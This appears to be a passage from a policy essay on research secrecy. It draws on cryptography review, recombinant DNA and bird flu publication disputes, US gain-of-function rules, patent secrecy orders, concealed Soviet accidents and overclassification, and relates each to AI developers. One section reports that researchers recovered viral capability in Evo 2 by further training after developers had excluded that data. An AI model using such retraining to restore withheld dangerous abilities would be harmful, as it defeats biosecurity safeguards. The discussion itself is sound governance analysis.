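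Outsiders also know much less this time. Newspapers reported the 1977 dispute within months, and by 1982 anyone could read how the review worked, how many papers it had covered and how often the NSA had objected. In 2026 the public learned of the pause from unnamed sources, weeks after it had reportedly begun. Some of that secrecy keeps the weaknesses hidden from attackers, but the government could disclose the rules and the number of findings it has reviewed without helping them.

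Giving the NSA a first look at findings would revive the conflict of interest behind the Data Encryption Standard. The agency would learn of a weakness before most of the people who need to fix it, and could use it to read foreign messages in the meantime. The appeal committee of 1981 offered a partial check on the agency's judgement, since the President's science adviser chose most of its members. A similar committee could decide when defenders should hear of a finding. Its members would need security clearances, which the Study Group lacked, to assess the agency's reasons any better than that group could.

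## Review of dangerous biology before funding and before publication

In 1981, cryptographers sent finished papers to the NSA. A few years earlier, molecular biologists had postponed certain experiments before anyone had done them, and publicly explained why.

### The moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms. Bacteria that take up this recombinant DNA copy it whenever they divide. Some of the researchers worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, such as a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal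 viruses into bacteria.

In 1939, Leo Szilard had asked physicists to continue their experiments but hide the results, because he feared that a hostile government would learn from them. Berg's group asked biologists to stop the experiments and kept nothing secret. Openness was suitable because Berg feared an accident, which does not become more likely when outsiders read about the risk.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. In a consensus statement, they kept a voluntary moratorium on some experiments and called for stricter containment in others. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Shea credits the statement with calming many public fears.

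Researchers everywhere appear to have observed the moratorium during the seven months before the meeting. They gave up fairly little by doing so, because few laboratories had mastered the technique, the pause had an end in sight, and nobody was yet selling products made with the technique. A pause among AI developers could also have an end date, but it would interrupt an existing business.

### Guidelines enforced through grants

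The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines sort experiments by risk and prescribe containment for each group. Every institution they cover must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews planned work and includes members from outside the institution. Institutions must report significant problems, violations and accidents within 30 days, and some exposures to dangerous agents immediately (NIH, 2026). Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post the committees' minutes online.

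The guidelines bind an institution only as a condition of NIH support, so a company that pays for its own research can ignore them. This gap mattered almost at once, because Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA commercially, opened in the year the guidelines appeared. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to industry and passed none, but in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory within its limits, including private ones.

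NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers biohazards in general, including natural microbes that cause human disease, and requires less paperwork for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October. The new policy would still apply only as a condition of NIH awards, so labs not bound by those conditions would remain uncovered.

### Scientists as their own regulators

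Senator Edward Kennedy praised the biologists' caution in 1975 but called it inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In his view, they had made public policy in private. Journalists attended the meeting and reported on it, but the people who would live near the laboratories had no vote in the decision.

The biologists could reply that nobody else understood the experiments well enough to judge them. Their first rules were also strict. NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1978 onwards as researchers gained experience without the accidents people had feared.

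Kennedy's criticism applies better to the organisers' choice of subject. They kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The guidelines that followed covered the danger of an experiment to laboratory workers and people nearby, but not what a hostile reader might do with the published results.

Biologists were still publishing such results decades later. Shea describes two published studies. In one, an Australian pest-control project unintentionally produced a mousepox virus able to infect vaccinated mice. In the other, an American team assembled poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Worries about work like this led the government to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, which proposed a system of oversight in June 2007. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*,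 the proposal was still awaiting an official response in late 2011, when two papers on bird flu arrived.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Most had probably caught it directly from birds, and it did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with NIH money, altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers most often use as substitutes for people. Such work might show health officials which changes in wild viruses to watch for, but it might also help someone start a pandemic.

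Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors and US officials wanted the board's advice on whether to publish the papers, and in what form. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to stop publication or order changes. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was also no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded biology project once they had been submitted to a journal.

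In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the main reason was that the expected benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse. The board was also concerned, to a lesser extent, about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work. Under the plan, selected researchers with a legitimate need would still receive the details.

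The existence of the viruses was no longer a secret. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September, and newspapers had repeated his remark that this was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The board could still keep the method secret, but after the publicity any hostile reader knew which papers to look for. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause lasted about a year.

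### Why restricted sharing failed

After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts with additional data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that on 30 March the board unanimously recommended full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further review and revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

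The official explanation was that the new data made the research look less dangerous. Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, gave a second reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. The board "couldn't make redaction work", because no international system existed for getting the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

Export law was part of the difficulty because, as Shea had warned, a project can lose its exemption from American export controls if it undergoes prepublication review. Publishing the papers in full would have avoided the problem, but sending a withheld methods section to a flu laboratory in Asia might have required a licence. Laboratories in the countries where the virus was circulating had some of the best reasons to want that section. Europe had a similar rule, and the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he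 sent his revised paper to *Science*. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without settling the principle.

Someone would also have had to decide who qualified to receive the details. A longer list includes more useful researchers but is harder to keep secure. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the details, and the recipients act independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100.

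The split vote is hard to interpret for the same reason. By March the board had new evidence about the virus and proof that its preferred compromise was unavailable. Some of the 12 may have thought the paper was safe to publish in full, while others may have thought only that publishing it was better than suppressing it. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, later complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce that result.

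Wasil and colleagues recommend a version of restricted sharing for AI companies. A company would store sensitive findings in a private, time-stamped repository to protect its claim to have made them first, and share them with people who had good reason to see them. The bird flu case suggests that companies should settle the list of recipients, the legal permissions and the responsible organisation before the first dangerous result turns up. Unlike the flu researchers, who could not take back a published methods section, AI companies can later withdraw outsiders' access to a model that stays on the company's own computers, as in Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos.

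### From manuscripts to proposals

The dispute exposed a basic weakness of reviewing manuscripts. By the time an editor receives a paper, the altered virus is in a freezer, the laboratory's staff know how to make it, and colleagues have probably heard about it at conferences. Review at that stage does nothing to prevent an accidental release. It also sets the government against a scientist who has finished years of work and wants credit for it. A funding agency that reviews the experiment beforehand can decline to pay for it.

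The government released its first policy for reviewing such research on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting on the papers. The board acknowledged that the new policy had informed its decision in a statement reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012). Some members may have found it easier to accept publication of the two papers because officials had promised to identify similar research earlier in future. Three more policies followed before the present one.

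| Year | What the policy added |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins |
| 2014 | Universities and other institutions had to make the same check themselves |
| 2017 | Health officials had to review proposals likely to create or use pathogens with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic |
| 2024 | A single policy replaced the earlier ones and covered many more agents and experiments |

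Between October 2014 and December 2017, the government also stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, while it decided on the rules. COGR, an association of research universities, said the 2024 policy "vastly" expanded the range of work needing review and placed substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators.

Reviewing proposals can miss dangerous results that researchers don't foresee, which is how the RSA grant got past the NSA. The Australian mousepox team did not set out to defeat a vaccine, so a reviewer reading its application would have had little reason to object. Early review therefore needs a second check while the work is under way, and that check depends on researchers reporting unexpected results. Institutions don't always report even accidents. Texas A&M University, for example, failed to tell federal authorities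 about infections in its laboratories.

### The 2025 order and what is in force

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The order also called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

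The US government's new policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas earlier policies mostly required closer review. It also drops lists of named agents. Research falls under the ban if it has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include an information hazard, so officials could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people would learn from its results.

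Borderline research, which the policy calls "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, has to pass through several stages:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and a review committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits.
2. If an agency is considering funding the work, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to ensure that the project does not turn into prohibited research.
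3. A single independent review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, after which the agency decides.
4. If the funded work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work raises no concern. These audits are useful because they can reveal risks that scientists did not declare. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

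The policy places few constraints on journals. It suggests that editors consider stricter review of papers on borderline research, and a scientist's safety plan may include warning a journal before submitting a paper. Fourteen years after the bird flu dispute, the United States still has no general compulsory review of unclassified biology papers.

Private research remains the largest gap. The government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous work in every American laboratory. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report relevant projects they fund from other sources, but those that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. The separate Federal Select Agent Program regulates private laboratories, but only if they hold pathogens or toxins on an official list.

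Most of the new review system was not yet working in autumn 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, with entries up to 16 November, still showed NIH's requirements as pending. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that projects flagged in 2025 stay paused until those requirements exist. The funding ban has replaced the 2024 policy, but the procedure that could clear borderline projects does not yet exist.

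About 40 projects are in that position, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of the next pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording leaves so much open that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that ending broad categories of work will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

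Lipsitch's objection seems the most serious. Scientists can read a list of agents and know whether it applies to their work, though the list will miss new dangers. A definition based on risk can cover an organism that nobody has yet imagined, but scientists must then guess how an official will judge their work. If they guess wrong, their institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years, so cautious universities will probably avoid some work that the government would have allowed. Rules that define dangerous AI research by its possible results would have the same problem, and a list of named methods would not keep up with changes in AI.

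### The open warning about mirror life

The new policy also prohibits funding for creating mirror organisms. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. The scientists released a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror cells before changing their minds.

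Publishing the warning was itself risky because it showed anyone seeking a catastrophic weapon where to look, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Openness was still reasonable for three reasons. First, the scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large effort, so a malicious reader could not act on the warning soon. Second, the people who most needed to hear it were researchers and funders who might otherwise have continued the work in good faith, and nobody could have reached them all in private. Third, a private agreement would have excluded the public from a decision about a danger to everyone, a criticism also made of Asilomar.

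The warning influenced policy quickly. The United States banned federal funding for the research 19 months later. Huxiu reports, however, that no government has yet prohibited the research by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. Some related work is valuable, since mirror-image molecules may make long-lasting drugs. The warning supported research on such molecules but opposed creating a living mirror-image cell. That boundary is hard to enforce, because better methods of making the molecules also bring scientists closer to making a whole organism.

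The case for openness is weaker when a reader could exploit a danger immediately. A company that discovers a quick way to defeat the safeguards on AI models is more like someone who finds a software flaw than like the mirror-life group, so it should tell other developers first.

### Sequences left out of biological AI models

Biologists now train AI models on DNA and protein sequences, much as other developers train language models on text. The models can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. Some developers have tried to limit misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

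EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, removed the sequences of viruses and of listed toxins from its data before it trained the open version of its ESM3 model in 2024. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a DNA model trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. Its developers reported that the model performed poorly on these viruses, as they had intended. They published the weights, code and the rest of the training data.

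This method withholds an ability without restricting the information, since anyone can still download most of the missing sequences from public databases. The developers also announced what they had removed, and outsiders could test whether the removal had worked. An AI company could likewise say which subjects it filters out of its training data without publishing the filtered material, though few companies disclose much about that data.

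Leaving dangerous data out of training gives limited protection because users can train an open model further. In 2025, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people and recovered some of the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder and more expensive, mainly for people without the skill to retrain a model. It protects better when the developer keeps the weights private or when the dangerous data are hard to obtain. But it also makes a model less useful to people designing vaccines against human viruses.

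Developers can leave out only data they recognise as dangerous, and future experiments may produce data more useful to an attacker than anything now in the public databases. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the governance of biological data and of biological AI tools as separate problems.

The American policy of July 2026 barely covers these models. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the policy sets up a group of agencies to follow developments but does not bar funding for biological research that uses AI. A federally funded scientist may design a dangerous organism on a computer if no country, institution or person of concern is involved, but must go through review before trying to build it. From 13 July 2027, NIH will add a check at that later stage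 by requiring the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that comply with a national screening policy.

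## What secrecy costs in innovation, safety and accountability

Reviewers can usually describe the harm that publishing a dangerous paper might do, but the harm of withholding it is harder to describe because nobody can point to an invention that never happened or an accident that a warning would have prevented. Old patent records offer a rare way to measure part of this harm.

### How a patent secrecy order works

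A patent gives an inventor the sole right to exploit an invention for a limited time in exchange for publishing it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American government suspend both the publication and the grant of the patent. Officials used it against George Davida's encryption device.

*Secrecy and License To Export* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, sets out the current procedure for keeping patent applications secret. If the head of a government agency believes that publishing an application would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. The office then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent, though it continues examining the application up to the point of approval. An order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. The mildest type of order mainly prevents unlawful exports, while a stricter type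 requires the application to be handled like any other classified document. An applicant can ask for the order to be lifted, but the office passes the request to a defence agency to decide. The office expects about five such requests a year.

Inventors can claim compensation for secrecy orders, but in a 1980 report the U.S. House of Representatives called this right "more illusory than real." The House counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders, and the department had rejected ten of them. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

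Secrecy orders can also outlast the reason for them. In 1963 the government imposed one on a patent application for tiles that absorb radar waves. The tiles were also classified, so the manufacturer could not simply throw the scrap away, and by 1970 it had 27,000 pounds. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because destroying the scrap would have cost about $650,000, but the secrecy order remained until 1975.

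At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures reproduced in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. Few orders fall on private inventors with no government connection; the patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, reports none in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The reason for the overall rise is unclear. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released the criteria it was using, so outsiders could not tell how far the orders reached.

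### What 11,000 wartime orders did to invention

The United States used secrecy orders far more heavily in the Second World War, when about one patent application in 25 received one. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied more than 11,000 of these orders, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications. A recommendation from any one agency was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree before the patent office would lift it. An official of the time described a natural tendency to "play it safe". On 30 November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders at once.

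Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and linked 6,353 of them to patents granted later. He compared these with other patents of the same technical class and year, including 13,131 that officials had reviewed and decided not to make secret. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret after 1945.

Gross measured follow-on invention mainly by citations, the references to earlier related inventions that the patent office prints on each new patent. Officials had picked out important inventions for secrecy, so secret patents eventually received more citations than others, and a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. He therefore compared inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods. An invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years when the orders ended, and one filed in 1945 for only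 a few months.

Longer secrecy seems to have reduced citations to patents from inventors and firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Among their patents from 1940, which stayed secret longer than those from 1945, secret ones were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than those that officials had reviewed and left open. Among patents from 1945, secret ones were about 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as one would expect of more important inventions. The difference suggests that longer secrecy lowered the chance of citation by about 13 points. The gap was mostly in citations from inventions filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded, so the secrecy orders appear to have delayed further work rather than ended whole lines of research.

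Gross found no such effect on the research office's contractors, possibly because they could ask for permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers.

Secrecy orders also changed what their recipients worked on. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of an owner's wartime applications in a field that were made secret, the owner was 2.7 points less likely to file any patent in that field in 1946–50. For owners with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the figure was 6.7 points. Some of the effect lasted into the late 1950s. Gross thinks owners cut back their research rather than continuing to invent and relying on trade secrets, because the effect was strongest among small firms, and large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

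The evidence on sales comes from one company. Gross searched five Du Pont product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had not reviewed appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference between the two groups had disappeared.

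The orders did keep technology out of public view. Gross reports that new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words in patents and books before 1945, and that their use then jumped. But this test covers only published text, so it cannot show whether spies copied drawings, or how much of the secrecy was due to ordinary military classification, which covered many of the same technologies.

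The wartime sample leaves other questions open. Patent applications had fallen by nearly half by 1943, and everyone expected the secrecy orders to end with the war. Peacetime orders that an agency can renew for decades might do more damage. Demand for military inventions also collapsed in 1945, which may explain part of the retreat from the affected fields. Gross could not measure the effect on American invention as a whole. The most heavily restricted fields grew quickly both before and after the war.

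AI developers mostly choose their own secrecy, so they avoid some of these harms. A company that keeps a training method to itself can still sell the model, which Du Pont could not do with a secret chemical. Secrecy still harms other researchers, and the company may gain from that. Gross points out that established firms can benefit when secrecy slows their rivals, and large firms suffered less from the wartime orders.

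### Two accidents that the Soviet Union concealed

The best evidence of how secrecy harms safety comes from a few accidents that governments hid and that later became public. Patent citations cannot measure this harm.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city that housed the plant's workers did not appear on maps. Fallout settled over an area where some 270,000 people lived. Soviet authorities moved about 10,000 of them, most after at least eight months, and did not tell them why. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights.

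The Central Intelligence Agency had reports of an accident within a few years but did not publish them. It may have wanted to protect its sources, though critics suspected it also wanted to protect the reputation of the American nuclear industry. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, mentioned the explosion in *New Scientist*, assuming Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish.

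Medvedev then gathered evidence from published Soviet studies of fish, plants and animals living with radioactive strontium. Soviet readers had used American physics journals in a similar way in the 1940s to infer secret work. The studies omitted the source of the contamination, but the species pointed to the Urals, and the size of the contaminated lakes ruled out a deliberate experiment. American documents released in 1977 supported him. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989, almost 32 years after it happened.

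In the second accident, in April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Doctors did not know at first what their patients had inhaled, and more than a week passed before a pathologist, Faina Abramova, identified anthrax. The authorities distributed antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records, but Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg hid tissue samples and notes.

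American officials said in 1980 that they suspected a leak from a military laboratory had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found plausible. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson led a team to the city to check, and in 1994 it reported in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on only one day that fitted the outbreak, 2 April.

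At both Mayak and Sverdlovsk, officials withheld information that could have protected people. Farmers downwind of Mayak needed to know that their milk and grain were contaminated, and doctors in Sverdlovsk needed to know which disease to treat. Operators of similar plants needed to know what had gone wrong. The United States also stored liquid waste from plutonium production in tanks, but American engineers could not study the Mayak failure while their own intelligence agency kept it secret. How much they would have learned is uncertain, because the waste differed chemically from one site to another.

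The Soviet Union could have explained the cooling failure at Mayak without helping anyone build a bomb. The accident at Sverdlovsk was harder to disclose, because an honest account would have exposed a biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to have. AI accidents will often resemble Mayak, because a developer can usually say what its model did and which safeguard failed without releasing the model or a working method of attack.

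The two cases became known because someone kept samples or could read the scientific literature, so we can't use them to estimate how many concealed accidents remain unknown. Both also come from a dictatorship with no free press. Democracies may do better, although the American record on radiation shows that democracy doesn't guarantee it.

### The human radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. There is little sign that the patients understood what they were receiving. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of them, and President Clinton set up an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported in October 1995.

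In December 1946 a doctor who had helped run the wartime medical programme recommended declassifying a report on two of the injected patients. According to the committee's account, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, he did not think the report revealed anything beyond what the rules already allowed. The new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, soon reversed the recommendation because it feared bad publicity and lawsuits.

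In an instruction dated 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote that the US Atomic Energy Commission should release no document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and should mark such documents secret. Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994) reports that the commission's insurance staff also screened documents for anything that might lead to claims. For decades afterwards, officials said that they had kept such work secret only to protect national security, according to the same newspaper's *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

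Staff applied the instruction more widely than intended. A May 1947 memo cited in the Department of Energy account describes declassification staff treating even routine health checks on plant workers as human experiments. Another officer thought that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret. Clerks who do not know a rule's real purpose tend to apply it too widely, and these staff had little reason to risk releasing something.

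The committee accepted that an intense national crisis can justify withholding information, but warned that the line between protecting the country and avoiding a hostile public reaction is not always clear. It also found that the government had not routinely created the records later investigators would need to understand its secret programmes, and had not properly kept the records it did create.

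The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged that the radiation itself had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failure to be honest about it, as quoted in the American Institute of Physics's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). Nobody can measure these two harms on the same scale, and missing records made the physical harm hard to assess. Still, the committee applied its judgement by recommending that the government compensate people whose participation officials had tried to hide to avoid liability or embarrassment, even if those people had suffered no physical injury.

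Loss of trust can also hurt an agency's legitimate work. Quist argues that needless secrecy about fallout from bomb tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility. AI companies face the same temptation as Haywood, because they can call an embarrassing test result too sensitive to publish.

### How much the American government classifies

Haywood's instruction was an extreme case of overclassification, which means marking information secret when its release would do no real harm, or keeping it secret for too long. In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan examined the problem, and its main idea was that secrecy is a form of regulation. Secrecy controls what citizens may know, much as ordinary regulations control what they may do, but citizens cannot read the secrecy rules or object to them.

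The commission also thought that too much secrecy weakens the protection of real secrets, because officials who see trivial documents marked secret stop taking the marking seriously. It wanted Congress to put the principles of classification into law and require officials to weigh the public's interest in knowing. Under its proposal, most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them. Congress passed no such general law, and presidents still govern most classification by executive order.

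For fiscal 2016, Price (2017), in *National Archives*, lists 39,240 original decisions, in which an official first determined that something was secret, and 55.2 million derivative ones, in which someone marked new material because it repeated an existing secret. That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one. These totals do not distinguish necessary decisions from unnecessary ones.

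Estimates of the cost have a similar weakness. InfoDOCKET (2018) gives an official figure of more than $18.39 billion a year for the whole system, which includes protecting secrets that everyone would agree to keep. Official totals have also had large gaps. The 2009 total left out the CIA and the biggest military intelligence agencies because their spending on secrecy was itself secret, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010).

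The figures have since become less useful. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) warns that agencies' cost data vary too much from year to year for reliable conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security-clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could not say whether the fall between 2021 and 2023 was real or due to accounting. The office oversees the classification system for the President, so probably nobody else knows the cost either.

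The office's inspections are more informative than its totals. It examined nine of the guides that employees use to decide what to classify and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the user's judgement. Nine guides from three organisations are a small sample, but vague guides would encourage employees to overclassify out of caution, as the 1947 memo described.

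The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, still lists overclassification among its main concerns in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board has been asking for the release of 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word intelligence summary compiled by the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission wanted the public to see these records, but they remain secret more than twenty years later.

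### Kantrowitz's argument that secret programmes decay

Haywood and the people who classify too much do harm to outsiders. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz thought secrecy eventually harms the secret programme too. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) takes its title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy.

Kantrowitz argues that technology improves as engineers try things and eliminate their errors. Ordinary errors are easy to correct, but powerful people want to preserve what he calls "cherished" errors for the sake of money, politics or prestige. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but in a secret project the critic can appeal only to superiors, who may have made the mistake themselves, so political strength decides the outcome.

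Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts, because people learn that they can use it to win promotion or defeat a rival agency, and others copy them when they see it work and go unpunished. President Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. Kantrowitz read the ban as a short list of what officials can use secrecy for.

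Kantrowitz argued that secrecy could help the Manhattan Project for a few years before it did much damage, because corruption takes time to spread and the project's scientists had brought their habits from open universities. He predicted that a permanent secret organisation would do worse. He proposed running small, unclassified research programmes alongside the secret ones, without access to their secrets, to give the public and politicians an independent basis for judging the secret work. His model was academic cryptography, which had given Americans early warning of weaknesses in their own codes.

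The essay offers few examples and hardly any data. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic review, objects that private companies develop most of their products in secret and do not seem to decay. One answer is that customers eventually test those products, while a secret weapon may go decades without a real test. An AI company is somewhere in between, because customers will notice if a model writes bad code but have little chance of discovering a flaw in the company's internal safety tests.

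Kantrowitz's argument fits the NSA less well. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small differences in the input change the output. IBM had discovered the method by 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard, but the NSA already knew it, and IBM had kept quiet at the agency's request. In 1974 the NSA had been working in secret for more than twenty years, yet it was well ahead of the universities.

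Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and the inventors of RSA. GCHQ made little use of the idea and did not reveal it until 1997. Secrecy had not stopped the agency from inventing, but it kept the invention from the academics and companies who would do the most with it. They had to develop their own versions, which internet commerce came to depend on.

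The American B-2 stealth bomber is another secret programme that worked. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) describes how the bomber's designers found their mistakes without public criticism. In 1981 a "red team", a group playing the enemy, tested the design against new Soviet-style air defences. Because of the results, the designers had to rework the aircraft to fly low as well as high.

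But the programme also began with open research. Engineers at Northrop, which built the bomber, relied on a Soviet physicist's openly published theory of how edges scatter radar waves. Northrop's early research was unclassified, and the Air Force gave a competitor, Lockheed, access to it. Strict secrecy began only in 1977, when the basic science already existed. In that respect the B-2 fits Kantrowitz's explanation of the Manhattan Project quite well.

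These successes refute the claim that long secrecy always ruins a technical organisation. They do not show that secrecy is harmless, because secret organisations publicise their successes more readily than their failures, and nobody knows how the NSA would have performed with more outside criticism. In the discussion below *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a critic of Kantrowitz accepts that secrecy does harm but sees no evidence that the harm grows steadily. This is the weak point of the theory, because if the harm stays roughly constant, an organisation can tolerate it for as long as the secret is worth it.

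### Which costs better oversight can reduce

Secrecy reduces follow-on invention even when its overseers are honest, because inventors cannot build on ideas they cannot see. The government can reduce this loss by ending secrecy sooner or by sharing the idea with more trusted people, as it did with its wartime contractors, but either step gives up some protection.

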